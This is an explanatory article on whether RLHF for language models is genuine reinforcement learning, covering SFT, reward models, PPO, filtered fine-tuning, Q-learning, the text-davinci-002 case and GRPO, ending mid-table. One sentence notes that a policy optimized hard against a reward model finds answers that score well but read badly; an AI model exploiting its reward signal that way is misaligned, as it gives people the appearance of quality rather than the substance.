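# Is RLHF for language models genuine reinforcement learning, and how does it compare with imitation learning?

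## Reinforcement learning, imitation learning and how language models are fine-tuned

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model after its main training, using people's judgements about which of its answers are better. It became widely known in late 2022, when OpenAI announced that it had trained ChatGPT this way. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and an optimizer then shifts the language model towards answers that this network scores highly. Before RLHF, the language model has already gone through a much longer training by imitation, in which it learns to predict text that people or other models wrote.

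Researchers disagree about whether RLHF belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning behind game-playing programs, or only borrows that field's algorithms. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has called it "just barely RL". Researchers also disagree about whether a model that learns from its own attempts can arrive at behaviour that was absent from the examples it was given.

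Whether a method counts as reinforcement learning doesn't determine whether it can discover anything new. A method can meet every textbook criterion for reinforcement learning and still find nothing new, because its attempts never stray far from what the model already did. Sampling a thousand answers and training the model to imitate the best few might well produce an answer that nobody had written down, though many textbooks would not call this reinforcement learning.

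### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system on the results of its own attempts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The *state* is the current temperature. The *action* is to turn the heater on or off. The *policy* is the rule that gives each available action a probability in each state. The *reward* is a number that scores each step, here 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Physics determines how fast the room warms or cools, and the thermostat can influence this only by switching the heater on or off.

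One more term, the *return*, covers the fact that a good action may pay off late. Suppose that each step with the heater on raises the temperature by two degrees, and that the room starts at 64°F. Three steps of heating take it to 66, 68 and 70 degrees and earn rewards of 0, 1 and 1. Three steps with the heater off earn nothing. The first step of heating scores no better than the first step of idling, and yet it is the right choice because of what it leads to. The return captures this by adding up the rewards:

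$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less than earlier ones. With γ = 1, the return of the heating sequence is 2; with γ = 0.9, it is 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71.

The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return. Nobody supplies the correct switch setting during training. Training starts with random flipping and makes actions that led to more reward more probable.

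### Learning from demonstrations

The same thermostat could instead learn from a log of how a resident worked the switch. Each entry pairs a temperature with what she did, and the log contains no rewards. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, separate imitation learning from reinforcement learning by this absence of rewards. The learner sees only an expert's behaviour and has to come close to the expert's performance on a reward it never observes. The simplest form of imitation learning, *behaviour cloning*, trains the learner to predict the expert's action from the state.

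The "expert" in imitation learning need not be good at the task. Foster and colleagues do not assume that the expert's policy is the best one, and they measure an imitator by the gap between the expert's expected return and its own. If the resident habitually overheats the room, a perfect imitator will too.

A well-known weakness of behaviour cloning is that a small mistake can take the learner into a state the log never covered, where its next guess is worse. Interactive forms of imitation learning address this by letting the learner act and then asking the expert what she would have done in the states it reached. The learner now makes its own attempts, but the feedback is still an action to copy rather than a score.

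Imitation learning is limited by how well the demonstrator performs, but it is useful because a behaviour is often easy to demonstrate even when a reward for it is hard to write down. It also needs no exploration, so it tends to use less data and train more stably.

### Language models as policies

A language model works on tokens, chunks of text that are often a word or part of one. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program draws one, appends it to the text and repeats. That is already a policy, and *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) spells out the correspondence: the state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is then the product of the token probabilities:

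$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here y_{<t} stands for the tokens before position t. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability equal to their product, 0.36.

One can equally treat the prompt as the state and the complete answer as a single action, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) do in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Both descriptions fit the same network, but the choice between them affects how much RLHF resembles ordinary reinforcement learning.

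*Pretraining* shows the model trillions of tokens from web pages, books and code, and adjusts its weights so that each token that actually came next becomes more probable. In the thermostat example, the author of the text corresponds to the resident, the text so far to the temperature, and the next token to what she did with the switch, so pretraining is behaviour cloning. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) treats models that predict text one token at a time as a special case of imitation learning and proves its results for the general setting.

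The product of pretraining is a faithful imitator of documents, which is not the same as a useful assistant. Given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", such a model may continue with a question about the capital of Germany, since lists of quiz questions do look like that. Lambert uses this example to motivate the next stage, *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains the model on prompts paired with good answers. The loss to be minimized is

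$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

where θ stands for the model's weights and y* for the demonstrated answer. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) flatly equates SFT with pretraining, apart from a much smaller and better dataset. In practice there are a few more differences. The loss usually counts only the tokens of the answer and skips those of the prompt, and the weights move in smaller steps: for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the peak learning rate fell from 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining to 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT.

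The formula has no term for the quality of y*, so the model is trained to reproduce mediocre answers as well as brilliant ones. Quality therefore has to be controlled earlier, when people choose what goes into the dataset. The demonstrator doesn't have to be human. Most of the roughly one million SFT examples behind Tülu 3, another open model from the same institute, are synthetic, generated with models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

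### The RLHF pipeline

The classic recipe comes from InstructGPT, which OpenAI published in 2022. It starts with SFT on about ten thousand examples, by Lambert's count. This gives a model that answers questions in the expected format.

Next, people compare answers, because choosing between two drafts is much easier than writing an ideal reply. Writing one is slow and expensive, and for qualities like tone or harmlessness there is no single correct reply. In the lecture slides *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of explaining the moon landing to a six-year-old. One draft says that the Apollo program "culminated in a successful lunar landing", and the other says that people built a special rocket. Most readers could pick the better draft at once, but few could write a formula for what makes it better. For InstructGPT,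 labellers ranked four to nine answers to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

These comparisons train the *reward model*. It is typically a copy of the SFT model with a small added layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt and an answer. To get from "this one is better" to a number, researchers use a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score and that the chance of preferring one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

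$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_1)}}{e^{r(x, y_1)} + e^{r(x, y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead gives 0.73, and a two-point lead gives 0.88. Adding 100 to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a reward of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with another answer's reward.

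Training minimizes −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where y_c is the answer the labeller chose and y_r is the one she rejected. The loss is 0.31 when the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores one point lower, so the correction is stronger in the second case. InstructGPT's reward model learned from comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts.

This is the first stage recognizable as reinforcement learning. For each batch of prompts (InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts in all), the language model generates answers, known as *rollouts*. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model's weights. The algorithm has usually been *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), one of the *policy gradient* methods, which raise or lower the probability of the actions the model sampled in proportion to how good the result was. In PPO, another network,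 the value model, predicts how much reward is still to come, and an answer that beats the prediction becomes more probable. PPO also limits how far a single update can usefully move the probabilities, because a large change based on one batch can wreck the model.

There is a second brake. The reward model is only an approximation of what people like, and a policy that chases its scores without restraint will sooner or later find answers that score well and read badly. So the quantity that training maximizes includes a penalty for drifting away from a *reference model*, normally the SFT model with its weights frozen:

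$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The left-hand term is the average reward, across prompts, of the answers that the model generates. The right-hand term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over those same answers. If the model assigns an answer twice the probability that the reference model does, the logarithm is 0.69, and 0.69β is subtracted from the reward for that answer. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started and reduces the reward model's influence.

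Two methods related to RLHF matter for both disputes. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) still trains the model on scores for its own attempts, but the scores come from a program that checks the answer instead of a reward model. The program might run unit tests on code or compare a result with the known solution. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) still uses human comparisons, but it trains the language model directly on the chosen and rejected answers with a classification loss, so it doesn't need a separate reward model or new samples from the model during training. *Preference fine-tuning* means any training on comparisons, with or without a reinforcement learning step.

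Current chatbots go through many more rounds of fine-tuning than InstructGPT did, and developers mix these methods. This makes it hard to attribute a finished model's abilities to any one method.

### One prompt, three answers

The arguments are easier to check by hand in a toy case with invented numbers, where a single prompt has exactly three possible answers, A, B and C.

| Answer | Probability under the model before fine-tuning | Reward | Share of the demonstrations |
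|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.5 | 95% |
| B | 0.09 | 0 | 5% |
| C | 0.01 | 1 | 0% |

To illustrate the table, suppose the prompt asks for a way to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 by hand. Answer A adds them one after another, which works but is slow. Answer B is a faulty shortcut that gives the wrong total, and a few demonstrators use it by mistake. Answer C pairs 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which makes fifty pairs that each add up to 101. In this example, nobody has ever written down the pairing trick.

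C is the good strategy that nobody demonstrated. The model almost never uses it at first, but can still produce it once in a hundred attempts because it builds answers token by token from pieces it learned elsewhere. Each answer counts as a single action, so its return equals its reward.

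## Which properties make a training method reinforcement learning

In the three-answer example, each attempt is a single action that receives a single reward. Only some definitions of reinforcement learning include training on this kind of problem, so the dispute about RLHF is partly about the definition.

### What the standard textbook requires

In the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) single out two features of reinforcement learning. The first is trial-and-error search, in which the learner isn't told which action is right and has to try actions to see what rewards follow. The second is delayed reward, which means that an action can change the situations that follow and, with them, all later rewards, as the first step of heating did for the thermostat.

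Trial and error is necessary because a reward evaluates only the action the learner took, whereas a label in supervised learning names the correct action. Sutton and Barto's first edition calls this kind of reward signal "evaluative feedback." In the three-answer example, a single demonstration of C would reveal the pairing trick, but a reward of 0.5 for A does not show whether a better answer exists. The model could produce A a thousand times, receive 0.5 each time and still have no information about C. Training therefore has to balance trying unfamiliar actions against repeating those that have brought the highest rewards so far. According to Sutton and Barto, this trade-off between exploration and exploitation does not arise in supervised learning, at least in its purest form.

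Sutton and Barto treat delayed reward as less essential than trial and error. They qualify it by saying that actions affect later rewards "in the most interesting and challenging cases", and their second chapter covers problems without it. In a *multi-armed bandit*, the learner chooses repeatedly among the same few actions with unknown payoffs, and no choice affects later rewards. In a *contextual bandit*, the learner also sees a situation before each choice, but the choice still affects only the immediate reward. The three-answer example is a bandit, and with many different prompts it would be a contextual bandit.

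Bandits also fit the book's formal framework, the *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, and the probability of each next state and reward given the current state and action. If actions don't affect the next state, the process is a contextual bandit. Setting the discount factor γ to zero similarly removes the future from the objective. The learner then aims only for the immediate reward, as Barto explains in a handbook chapter also titled *Reinforcement Learning*. A thermostat trained with γ = 0 would not learn to prefer heating to idling at 64°F, since both earn 0 at the next step.

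Reinforcement learning has a broad and a narrow definition, and people can cite the same textbook for either. The broad definition requires trial and error with evaluative feedback, and it includes bandits. The narrow one also requires actions to have delayed consequences.

People who disagree about whether RLHF is reinforcement learning may also be talking about different things. Sutton and Barto use "reinforcement learning" for a type of problem, the methods that solve it and the field that studies both, and they blame many confusions on a failure to keep problem and method apart. Delayed reward is a property of the problem, and an algorithm like PPO runs equally well on a bandit, which has no delayed reward. So someone who calls RLHF reinforcement learning because it uses PPO can be right about the method, while someone who replies that it is "only a bandit" can be right about the problem.

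The book counts any method well suited to solving such problems as a reinforcement learning method. This broad rule leaves borderline cases open. The most important of these for language models is *filtered fine-tuning*, which samples answers from the model, keeps the good ones and runs SFT on them. The update is plain imitation, but the model is imitating its own attempts, selected by a score.

### Three traits instead of one label

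Commenters on Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) disagreed about whether filtered fine-tuning counts as RLHF. Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, and in the post he defends that work against the charge that it mainly made AI systems more profitable and so sped up dangerous progress. Part of his defence is that imitation learning works nearly as well. Commenters looked for evidence in two OpenAI models, but they could not agree on whether the older one, which was trained with filtered fine-tuning, was an RLHF model. One of them observed that some people used "RLHF" only for PPO against a reward model, while others used it for any RL technique whose reward comes from human reviewers, which includes filtered fine-tuning.

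A sceptic objected that supervised fine-tuning assigns no credit over time, so it doesn't train a model to aim for states with high reward. The defender of the wider use of "RL" replied that repeatedly sampling rollouts from the model, scoring them and imitating the best counts as RL, because the cycle as a whole moves the model towards higher reward. The defender did not count imitating human experts as RL. Another participant still found this use of the term "super confusing".

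The sceptic then argued that in RL, unlike imitation, a reward earned in some state should make the policy more likely to reach that state in general, including by routes other than the one it took. Small differences in reward should also be able to produce large differences in behaviour, because training ends at the policy with the highest expected reward. On this view, Q-learning is a central example of RL, and REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, is "like 75% RL". The sceptic admitted that this account was rather fuzzy and proposed examining each trait separately instead of asking which combination deserves the name. The traits are online data (attempts that the current model generates during training), credit assignment by state, and convergence to a sharp optimum.

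Asking which properties of reinforcement learning a training method has is better than asking whether it is reinforcement learning. Each property has consequences that one can calculate, and a method can have one property without the others.

### A route that no trajectory contained

At first the defender doubted that credit assignment separated the methods at all. If a model has only ever reached a rewarding state by one route and now stands at the start of another, neither Q-learning nor REINFORCE has any record of where the second route leads. The sceptic replied with a slightly larger example.

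There are five states, s1 to s5. Arriving at s3 earns a high reward, s4 a medium one and s5 a low one; let these be 10, 6 and 1. The training data contain three trajectories:

- s2 → s3
- s1 → s4
- s1 → s2 → s5

The best route from s1 is s1 → s2 → s3, and no trajectory contains it.

REINFORCE runs a trajectory to its end and then changes the probability of every action in it in proportion to the return. The move from s1 to s2 occurred once, in a trajectory that ended at s5, so its return is 1. The move from s1 to s4 has a return of 6, so REINFORCE favours s4. Filtered fine-tuning also favours s4 if the filter keeps only trajectories with a return of at least 6, because it discards the third trajectory and the only move from s1 left to imitate is the one to s4.

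Q-learning estimates a value Q(s, a) for every action in every state, namely the return that follows if all later choices are the best ones known. In its simplest form, the update is

$$Q(s, a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where r is the immediate reward and s′ the state that the action leads to. With γ = 1, the values from s2 are 10 for moving to s3 and 1 for moving to s5. The move from s1 to s2 earns nothing at once, but the best continuation from s2 is worth 10, so the move is worth 10 as well.

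| Move | Return in the data | Value under Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| s2 → s3 | 10 | 10 |
| s2 → s5 | 1 | 1 |
| s1 → s4 | 6 | 6 |
| s1 → s2 | 1 | 10 |

The columns differ only in the last row, and that difference changes the decision at s1. Q-learning joins the first move of the third trajectory to the only move of the first trajectory. REINFORCE and filtered fine-tuning need further exploration, in which the model moves from s1 to s2 again and this time continues to s3. The defender accepted this point.

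Actor-critic methods fall in between, training a policy, the actor, alongside a critic, which has the same role as the value model in PPO. The usual critic estimates the average outcome under the current policy, while Q-learning uses the best outcome. After one visit to s3 and one to s5, the average from s2 is 5.5, so s4, at 6, still looks better than s2. As the actor learns to choose s3 from s2, the average rises towards 10 and the preference at s1 switches to s2. This takes more attempts from s2, but none of them has to start at s1.

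The sceptic wondered whether the example merely gave a new name to algorithms that work on offline data, which would hardly be a crucial distinction. The sceptic was also unsure how much of the advantage carries over to complex environments, because Q-learning gets it here by looking only one step ahead. The trick also depends on two trajectories passing through the same state. This is common in a maze but much rarer in text, if the state is everything written so far, because two different openings then never lead to the same state.

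### Where repeated filtering stops

The three-answer example shows why convergence matters. The model starts with probabilities of 0.90 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.01 for C, and the rewards are 0.5, 0 and 1. Suppose the filter keeps every answer with a reward of at least 0.5. It discards B and keeps A and C in a ratio of 90 to 1. A model that imitates the kept answers exactly produces A with probability 0.90/0.91, or 98.9%, and C with probability 0.01/0.91, or 1.1%.

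In the next round, every answer passes the filter. The model imitates its own unchanged output, and the probabilities stay at 98.9% and 1.1% however often the cycle repeats. The average reward has gone up from 0.46 to about 0.51, although the best answer earns 1. (This assumes so many samples that chance plays no part. With only 100 kept answers, there is about a one in three chance that none of them is C, and an exact imitator would then never produce C again.)

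Reward maximization has a different end point. The average reward is 0.5 times the probability of A plus 1 times the probability of C, so it is highest when C has all the probability. Without a KL penalty, REINFORCE keeps shifting probability towards C as long as C appears among the samples, which at the start happens about once in a hundred attempts. If C's reward were only 0.51, training would reach the same end point more slowly. The filter treats rewards of 0.51, 1 and 100 alike.

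The fixed threshold limits the model, not imitation itself. The sceptic in the thread drew the same distinction, arguing that if all sufficiently good attempts land in the same bucket, the model never gets better than a typical member of that bucket, but if the chance of a high rating rises with the true reward, repeated filtering converges to the best attempts. Suppose the filter keeps each answer with a probability equal to its reward, so that C always survives, A survives half the time and B never does. The ratio of C to A starts at 1 to 90 and doubles every round. After seven rounds it is 128 to 90, and C has 59% of the probability. After fourteen rounds C has more than 99%. A threshold of 0.6 would leave only C after one round, but someone would have to know to set it above 0.5.

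Whether filtered fine-tuning has the third trait therefore depends on a detail that developers may not even report.

### The case of text-davinci-002

For most of 2022, nearly everyone thought text-davinci-002, the older model in the argument under Christiano's post, was an RLHF model. OpenAI had announced its instruction-following models that January, together with the InstructGPT research that described the RLHF recipe. It mentioned in a side note that the models it offered to developers used the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different" training method, but few readers noticed. In a later forum discussion, *OpenAI lied about SFT vs. RLHF* (2025), one participant thought that OpenAI had not lied outright but had done little as an organization to clear up the confusion. Another challenged people to name anyone who had read the documentation correctly during the ten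 months before OpenAI published the details.

The mistake affected research. In a post titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", the pseudonymous writer Janus had documented strange habits of text-davinci-002. *Mode collapse* means that a model puts most of its probability on a few outputs. When asked for a random number, for example, text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Janus also found "attractors", outputs that the model drifted towards from many different beginnings. RLHF seemed a natural explanation because pretraining penalizes a model for being more certain than the data warrant, whereas RL concentrates probability on whatever scores best.

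Then several sources told Janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. Janus's *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) asks readers to replace "RLHF" with "mystery method" throughout the original post. OpenAI soon explained in an index of its models that it had trained the model with FeedME ("feedback made easy"), which is supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on model samples that labellers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. OpenAI had trained only the model's successor, text-davinci-003, with PPO against a reward model.

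RL did not cause this model's collapse in variety or its improvement in following instructions, at least not directly, although people had credited it with both. In the three-answer example, discarding B cuts the entropy of the model's output, a measure of its variety, from 0.52 to 0.09 bits, although the filter never gets close to the best answer. Such a collapse is therefore poor evidence of RL. As for following instructions, a commenter under Christiano's post who had used OpenAI's models on most days for about a year saw a large improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002, and a much less clear one from there to text-davinci-003. Christiano likewise called the difference between the two later models modest. Another user disagreed and found ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue than text-davinci-002.

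These are impressions, and the models differ in more than their fine-tuning. According to one commenter, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 share a newer base model, GPT-3.5, so part of the improvement over GPT-3 may not come from FeedME.

RL may even have contributed to the collapse indirectly. When asked about the highly rated samples, Jan Leike, who had taken over Christiano's team at OpenAI, said they came from "a mix of previously trained models", with very few from base models, if any. If some of those models had gone through RLHF, FeedME may have passed on their habits. Janus also knew of RLHF models with the same symptoms. The case shows that mode collapse in a model doesn't prove it was trained with RL, but it leaves open whether filtering samples by human ratings would have produced the same habits if none of the earlier models had been trained with RL.

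FeedME also doesn't meet the wider definition of "RL" proposed in a comment on Christiano's post. That definition required rollouts from the model being trained and a repeated cycle. The samples for text-davinci-002 came from a mix of earlier models, and a rating of 7 out of 7 puts good and superb answers in the same bucket.

### Six methods on each criterion

Online data do not distinguish RL from imitation learning. DAgger (dataset aggregation), the best-known interactive form of imitation learning, builds a growing dataset of an expert's corrections in states the learner itself reached. Its data are therefore online, but people don't call it RL. Q-learning is clearly RL, even though it can learn from a fixed log of somebody else's attempts.

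Under the broad definition, the methods below DAgger in the table count as RL because their feedback is a score rather than a named action. A stricter definition that requires credit by state would count only the methods below REINFORCE. This seems too strict, since Sutton and Barto devote a section of their book to REINFORCE, so credit by state is better understood as a strength of some RL methods than as a requirement. The column on delayed reward records whether a method can handle it, because whether any reward is actually delayed depends on the task. The last column assumes unlimited exploration, no KL penalty and a problem small enough to solve exactly, so its guarantees don't extend to large neural networks.

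| Method | Online data | Feedback is a score | Copes with delayed reward | Credit by state | Converges to the single best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | No | No | Has no reward | No | No, to the demonstrator's policy |
| DAgger | Yes | No | Has no reward | No | No, to the expert's policy |
| Filtered fine-tuning | Yes, if each round samples afresh | Yes, but reduced to keep or discard | Yes, by judging whole attempts | No | Depends on the filter |
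| REINFORCE | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the return | No | Yes |
| Actor-critic methods | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes, as an average under the current policy | Yes |
| Q-learning | Optional | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

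## Do RLHF's task and update rule fit the definition?

PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, is an actor-critic method, which is a standard type of reinforcement learning algorithm. Sceptics doubt that answering a prompt calls for such a method, and they point out that the update looks a lot like supervised fine-tuning.

### One task, two descriptions

In the token-by-token description, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, describe this as a Markov decision process in which each transition always appends the chosen token. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches the length limit, and the reward model then scores the finished text. Apart from the KL penalty, the reward at every earlier step is zero.

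In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues call these dynamics "deterministic, known, and tree-structured". Because the dynamics are known, nobody has to run an experiment to find out what happens when the model writes a word. The tree structure rules out the shortcut that Q-learning found through the five states.

In the bandit description, the prompt is the situation, the complete answer is the only action, and the episode ends when the reward arrives. With the 32,000-token vocabulary of the early Llama models, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. The model can't try every action many times, as a learner can in a textbook bandit, so it has to generalize from the few answers it has tried to similar ones.

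For the simplest algorithms it makes no difference which description one picks. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the whole answer is one action, REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of the left-hand side by the reward. If each token is an action, it multiplies the gradient of each term on the right-hand side by the return from that token onwards. With γ = 1 and a single reward at the end, that return equals the reward for every token, so the two updates are identical. They differ only when an algorithm uses quantities computed for unfinished answers, such as the predictions of PPO's value model after each token.

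So a token can have later consequences even when RLHF is described as a bandit problem. In the sum from 1 to 100, a model that opens with "Pair 1 with 100" is almost certain to produce answer C. The bandit description treats the whole response as one action, which includes those consequences. One can describe any task this way if its starting point is known and each step has a predictable result. For example, a route through a maze is a sequence of turns, but one could list all the turns in advance and call the list a single action.

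### An environment made of the model itself

In *RLHF without RL*, a post on the blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR, Panchenko (2024) argues that RLHF lacks crucial components of reinforcement learning. He argues that it involves no sequential decisions because the language model can be treated as a direct mapping from prompts to complete answers, which makes RLHF "at best" a contextual bandit.

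Panchenko finds the flow of information more troubling. In ordinary online RL, the learner gets new information about the world by acting in it, but in RLHF the language model's own text is the whole environment. The only information not already in the model is how people ranked the answers it wrote. Those rankings go into the reward model before the RL stage starts, so the RL stage adds no new information. He concludes that RLHF is not really online RL and has more in common with offline RL or supervised learning, and cites as support the success of DPO, which pursues the same objective without sampling.

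If this is right, RLHF is offline RL, which is still RL. For example, Q-learning on a fixed log of another agent's attempts is undisputedly RL.

The information argument would also exclude AlphaGo Zero, a standard example of reinforcement learning. DeepMind trained it in 2017 by having it play Go against itself. Its environment consisted of its own moves and the known, deterministic rules of Go, including the rule for deciding who won, so no outside information entered once the programmers had written down the rules. What the program gained was the results of a very long computation from those rules. Swamy and colleagues accept the general form of the information argument, that passing preferences through a reward model can only lose information and sampling from the policy cannot create any. They therefore find it puzzling that training on fresh samples tends to beat training on the fixed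 comparisons.

RLHF still differs from Go in that a reward model's scores are unreliable for answers unlike those the labellers saw, whereas the rules of Go correctly determine the result of any game, however unusual.

New data can also arrive during RLHF. Chaudhari and colleagues describe a loop in which people judge the partly trained model's outputs, the developers update the reward model, and RL resumes. Suppose the policy has begun to produce answer C. Labellers now see the pairing trick for the first time, and their verdict on it was in neither the earlier comparisons nor the model. The labellers then act as a slow environment that responds once per round. RLVR can get new information faster. For example, running unit tests on a new program may give a result that nobody expected, although a plain pass or fail carries at most one bit.

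Panchenko himself exempts settings with "an actual environment", such as tool use and robotics. For example, a model that answers questions with a search engine writes a query, reads the results, and decides whether to search again, open a page or answer. The state now contains text that the model didn't write and couldn't foresee. One can't write down the whole sequence in advance, because the best third step depends on the results of the second. One could only fix a rule that covers every possible result, and such a rule is a policy.

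The gradient barely changes. The probability of a complete attempt τ is now a product of the model's choices a and the tool's replies o, where s is the text so far:

$$P(\tau) = \prod_j \pi_\theta(a_j \mid s_j)\; P(o_j \mid s_j, a_j)$$

The logarithm turns the tool's part into a separate sum that doesn't depend on the weights θ, so it drops out of the gradient. In practice, developers train only on the tokens the model wrote. *WebResearcher* (2025), a paper on a system for long web searches, describes a training stage that does this, treating the tools' outputs as given context.

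That stage is filtered imitation, however, because prompted language models generate the research attempts and the developers keep only those whose final answer exactly matches the reference. Imitation can therefore train a model on a fully sequential task, just as PPO can run on a bandit problem, so a model that acts as an agent was not necessarily trained with RL.

### Two gradients side by side

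Chaudhari and colleagues also compare the update rules directly. For SFT and for REINFORCE, the average gradients for a prompt x are

$$\nabla_{\text{SFT}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{demonstrator}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

$$\nabla_{\text{RL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The SFT and RL updates both contain the same term, the direction in weight space that makes answer y more probable. SFT multiplies this term by 1 for every demonstration, while RL uses the model's own answers and multiplies the term by each answer's reward.

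The three-answer example shows how much this matters. Suppose the model has one adjustable number per answer, its *logit*, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits. The SFT gradient on an answer's logit is its share of the demonstrations minus its current probability. For C, that is 0 − 0.01 = −0.01. The expected policy gradient is the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The average reward is 0.46 at the start, so the expected policy gradient for C is 0.01 × (1 − 0.46) ≈ 0.005.

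| Answer | Current probability | SFT gradient | Expected policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | +0.05 | +0.036 |
| B | 0.09 | −0.04 | −0.041 |
| C | 0.01 | −0.01 | +0.005 |

Both methods raise A's logit and lower B's by similar amounts. Imitation lowers C's logit because no demonstrator used C, but RL raises it because C scores best. The increase is small because C appears in only one attempt out of a hundred.

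It is so weak that C's probability at first falls under RL too, from 1% to about 0.6% with steps of size 1, because A's logit rises faster than C's and probabilities depend on the differences between logits. C's probability recovers only when B's is close to zero and A's reward of 0.5 is barely above the average, and it takes more than 300 steps to reach one half. Under SFT, C's probability also falls, but it never recovers. After 50 steps, both models would write A nearly all the time, and someone who stopped the runs there might well conclude that the methods do the same thing.

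### The case for "RL in name only"

The most detailed argument that current training amounts to SFT targets *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. GRPO needs no value model. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, scores them, and gives each answer an *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

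If two of eight answers are correct and rewards are 1 or 0, each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing.

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) attribute the resemblance to SFT to two modelling assumptions. The first is that the state is only the sequence of past actions, so writing tokens just builds up an answer and the task reduces to a contextual bandit. The second is that the reward comes only at the end and GRPO spreads the resulting advantage evenly over all tokens, without determining which ones deserved it.

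They then simplify the GRPO objective step by step. They drop the KL penalty, citing recent work that found little effect from it. They assume that the updated model is still close enough to the one that wrote the samples for the PPO-style clipping never to take effect. The advantage is the same for every token of an answer, so it moves outside the sum over tokens. Finally, with rewards of 1 or 0, all correct answers to a prompt share one advantage A⁺ and all wrong ones share another, A⁻. For fresh samples, what remains is

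$$\frac{1}{G}\Big[A^{+}\!\!\sum_{\text{correct } i}\frac{\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{|y_i|} \;+\; A^{-}\!\!\sum_{\text{wrong } i}\frac{\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{|y_i|}\Big]$$

where |y_i| is the length of the answer in tokens. The left-hand sum is an SFT gradient on correct answers. The right-hand sum is an SFT gradient on wrong answers, and the negative A⁻ reverses its direction. Samineni and colleagues call training of this kind filtered iterative SFT, and they test a version that replaces the advantages with constant, equal weights for correct and wrong answers. They also test versions that use only the correct or only the wrong ones.

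The tests use GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and Countdown, a puzzle in which one combines three or four numbers by arithmetic to hit a target. These are the percentages of problems solved by two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba:

| Model and test | Before training | GRPO | Correct and wrong answers, equal weights | Correct answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
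| 0.5B, GSM8K | 0.07 | 55.9 | 55.7 | 51.7 | 55.3 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 22.7 | 78.2 | 76.4 | 75.0 | 76.0 |
| 0.5B, Countdown | 0.05 | 37.7 | 37.9 | 44.0 | 0 |
| 1.5B, Countdown | 0.09 | 71.4 | 65.9 | 53.6 | 0 |

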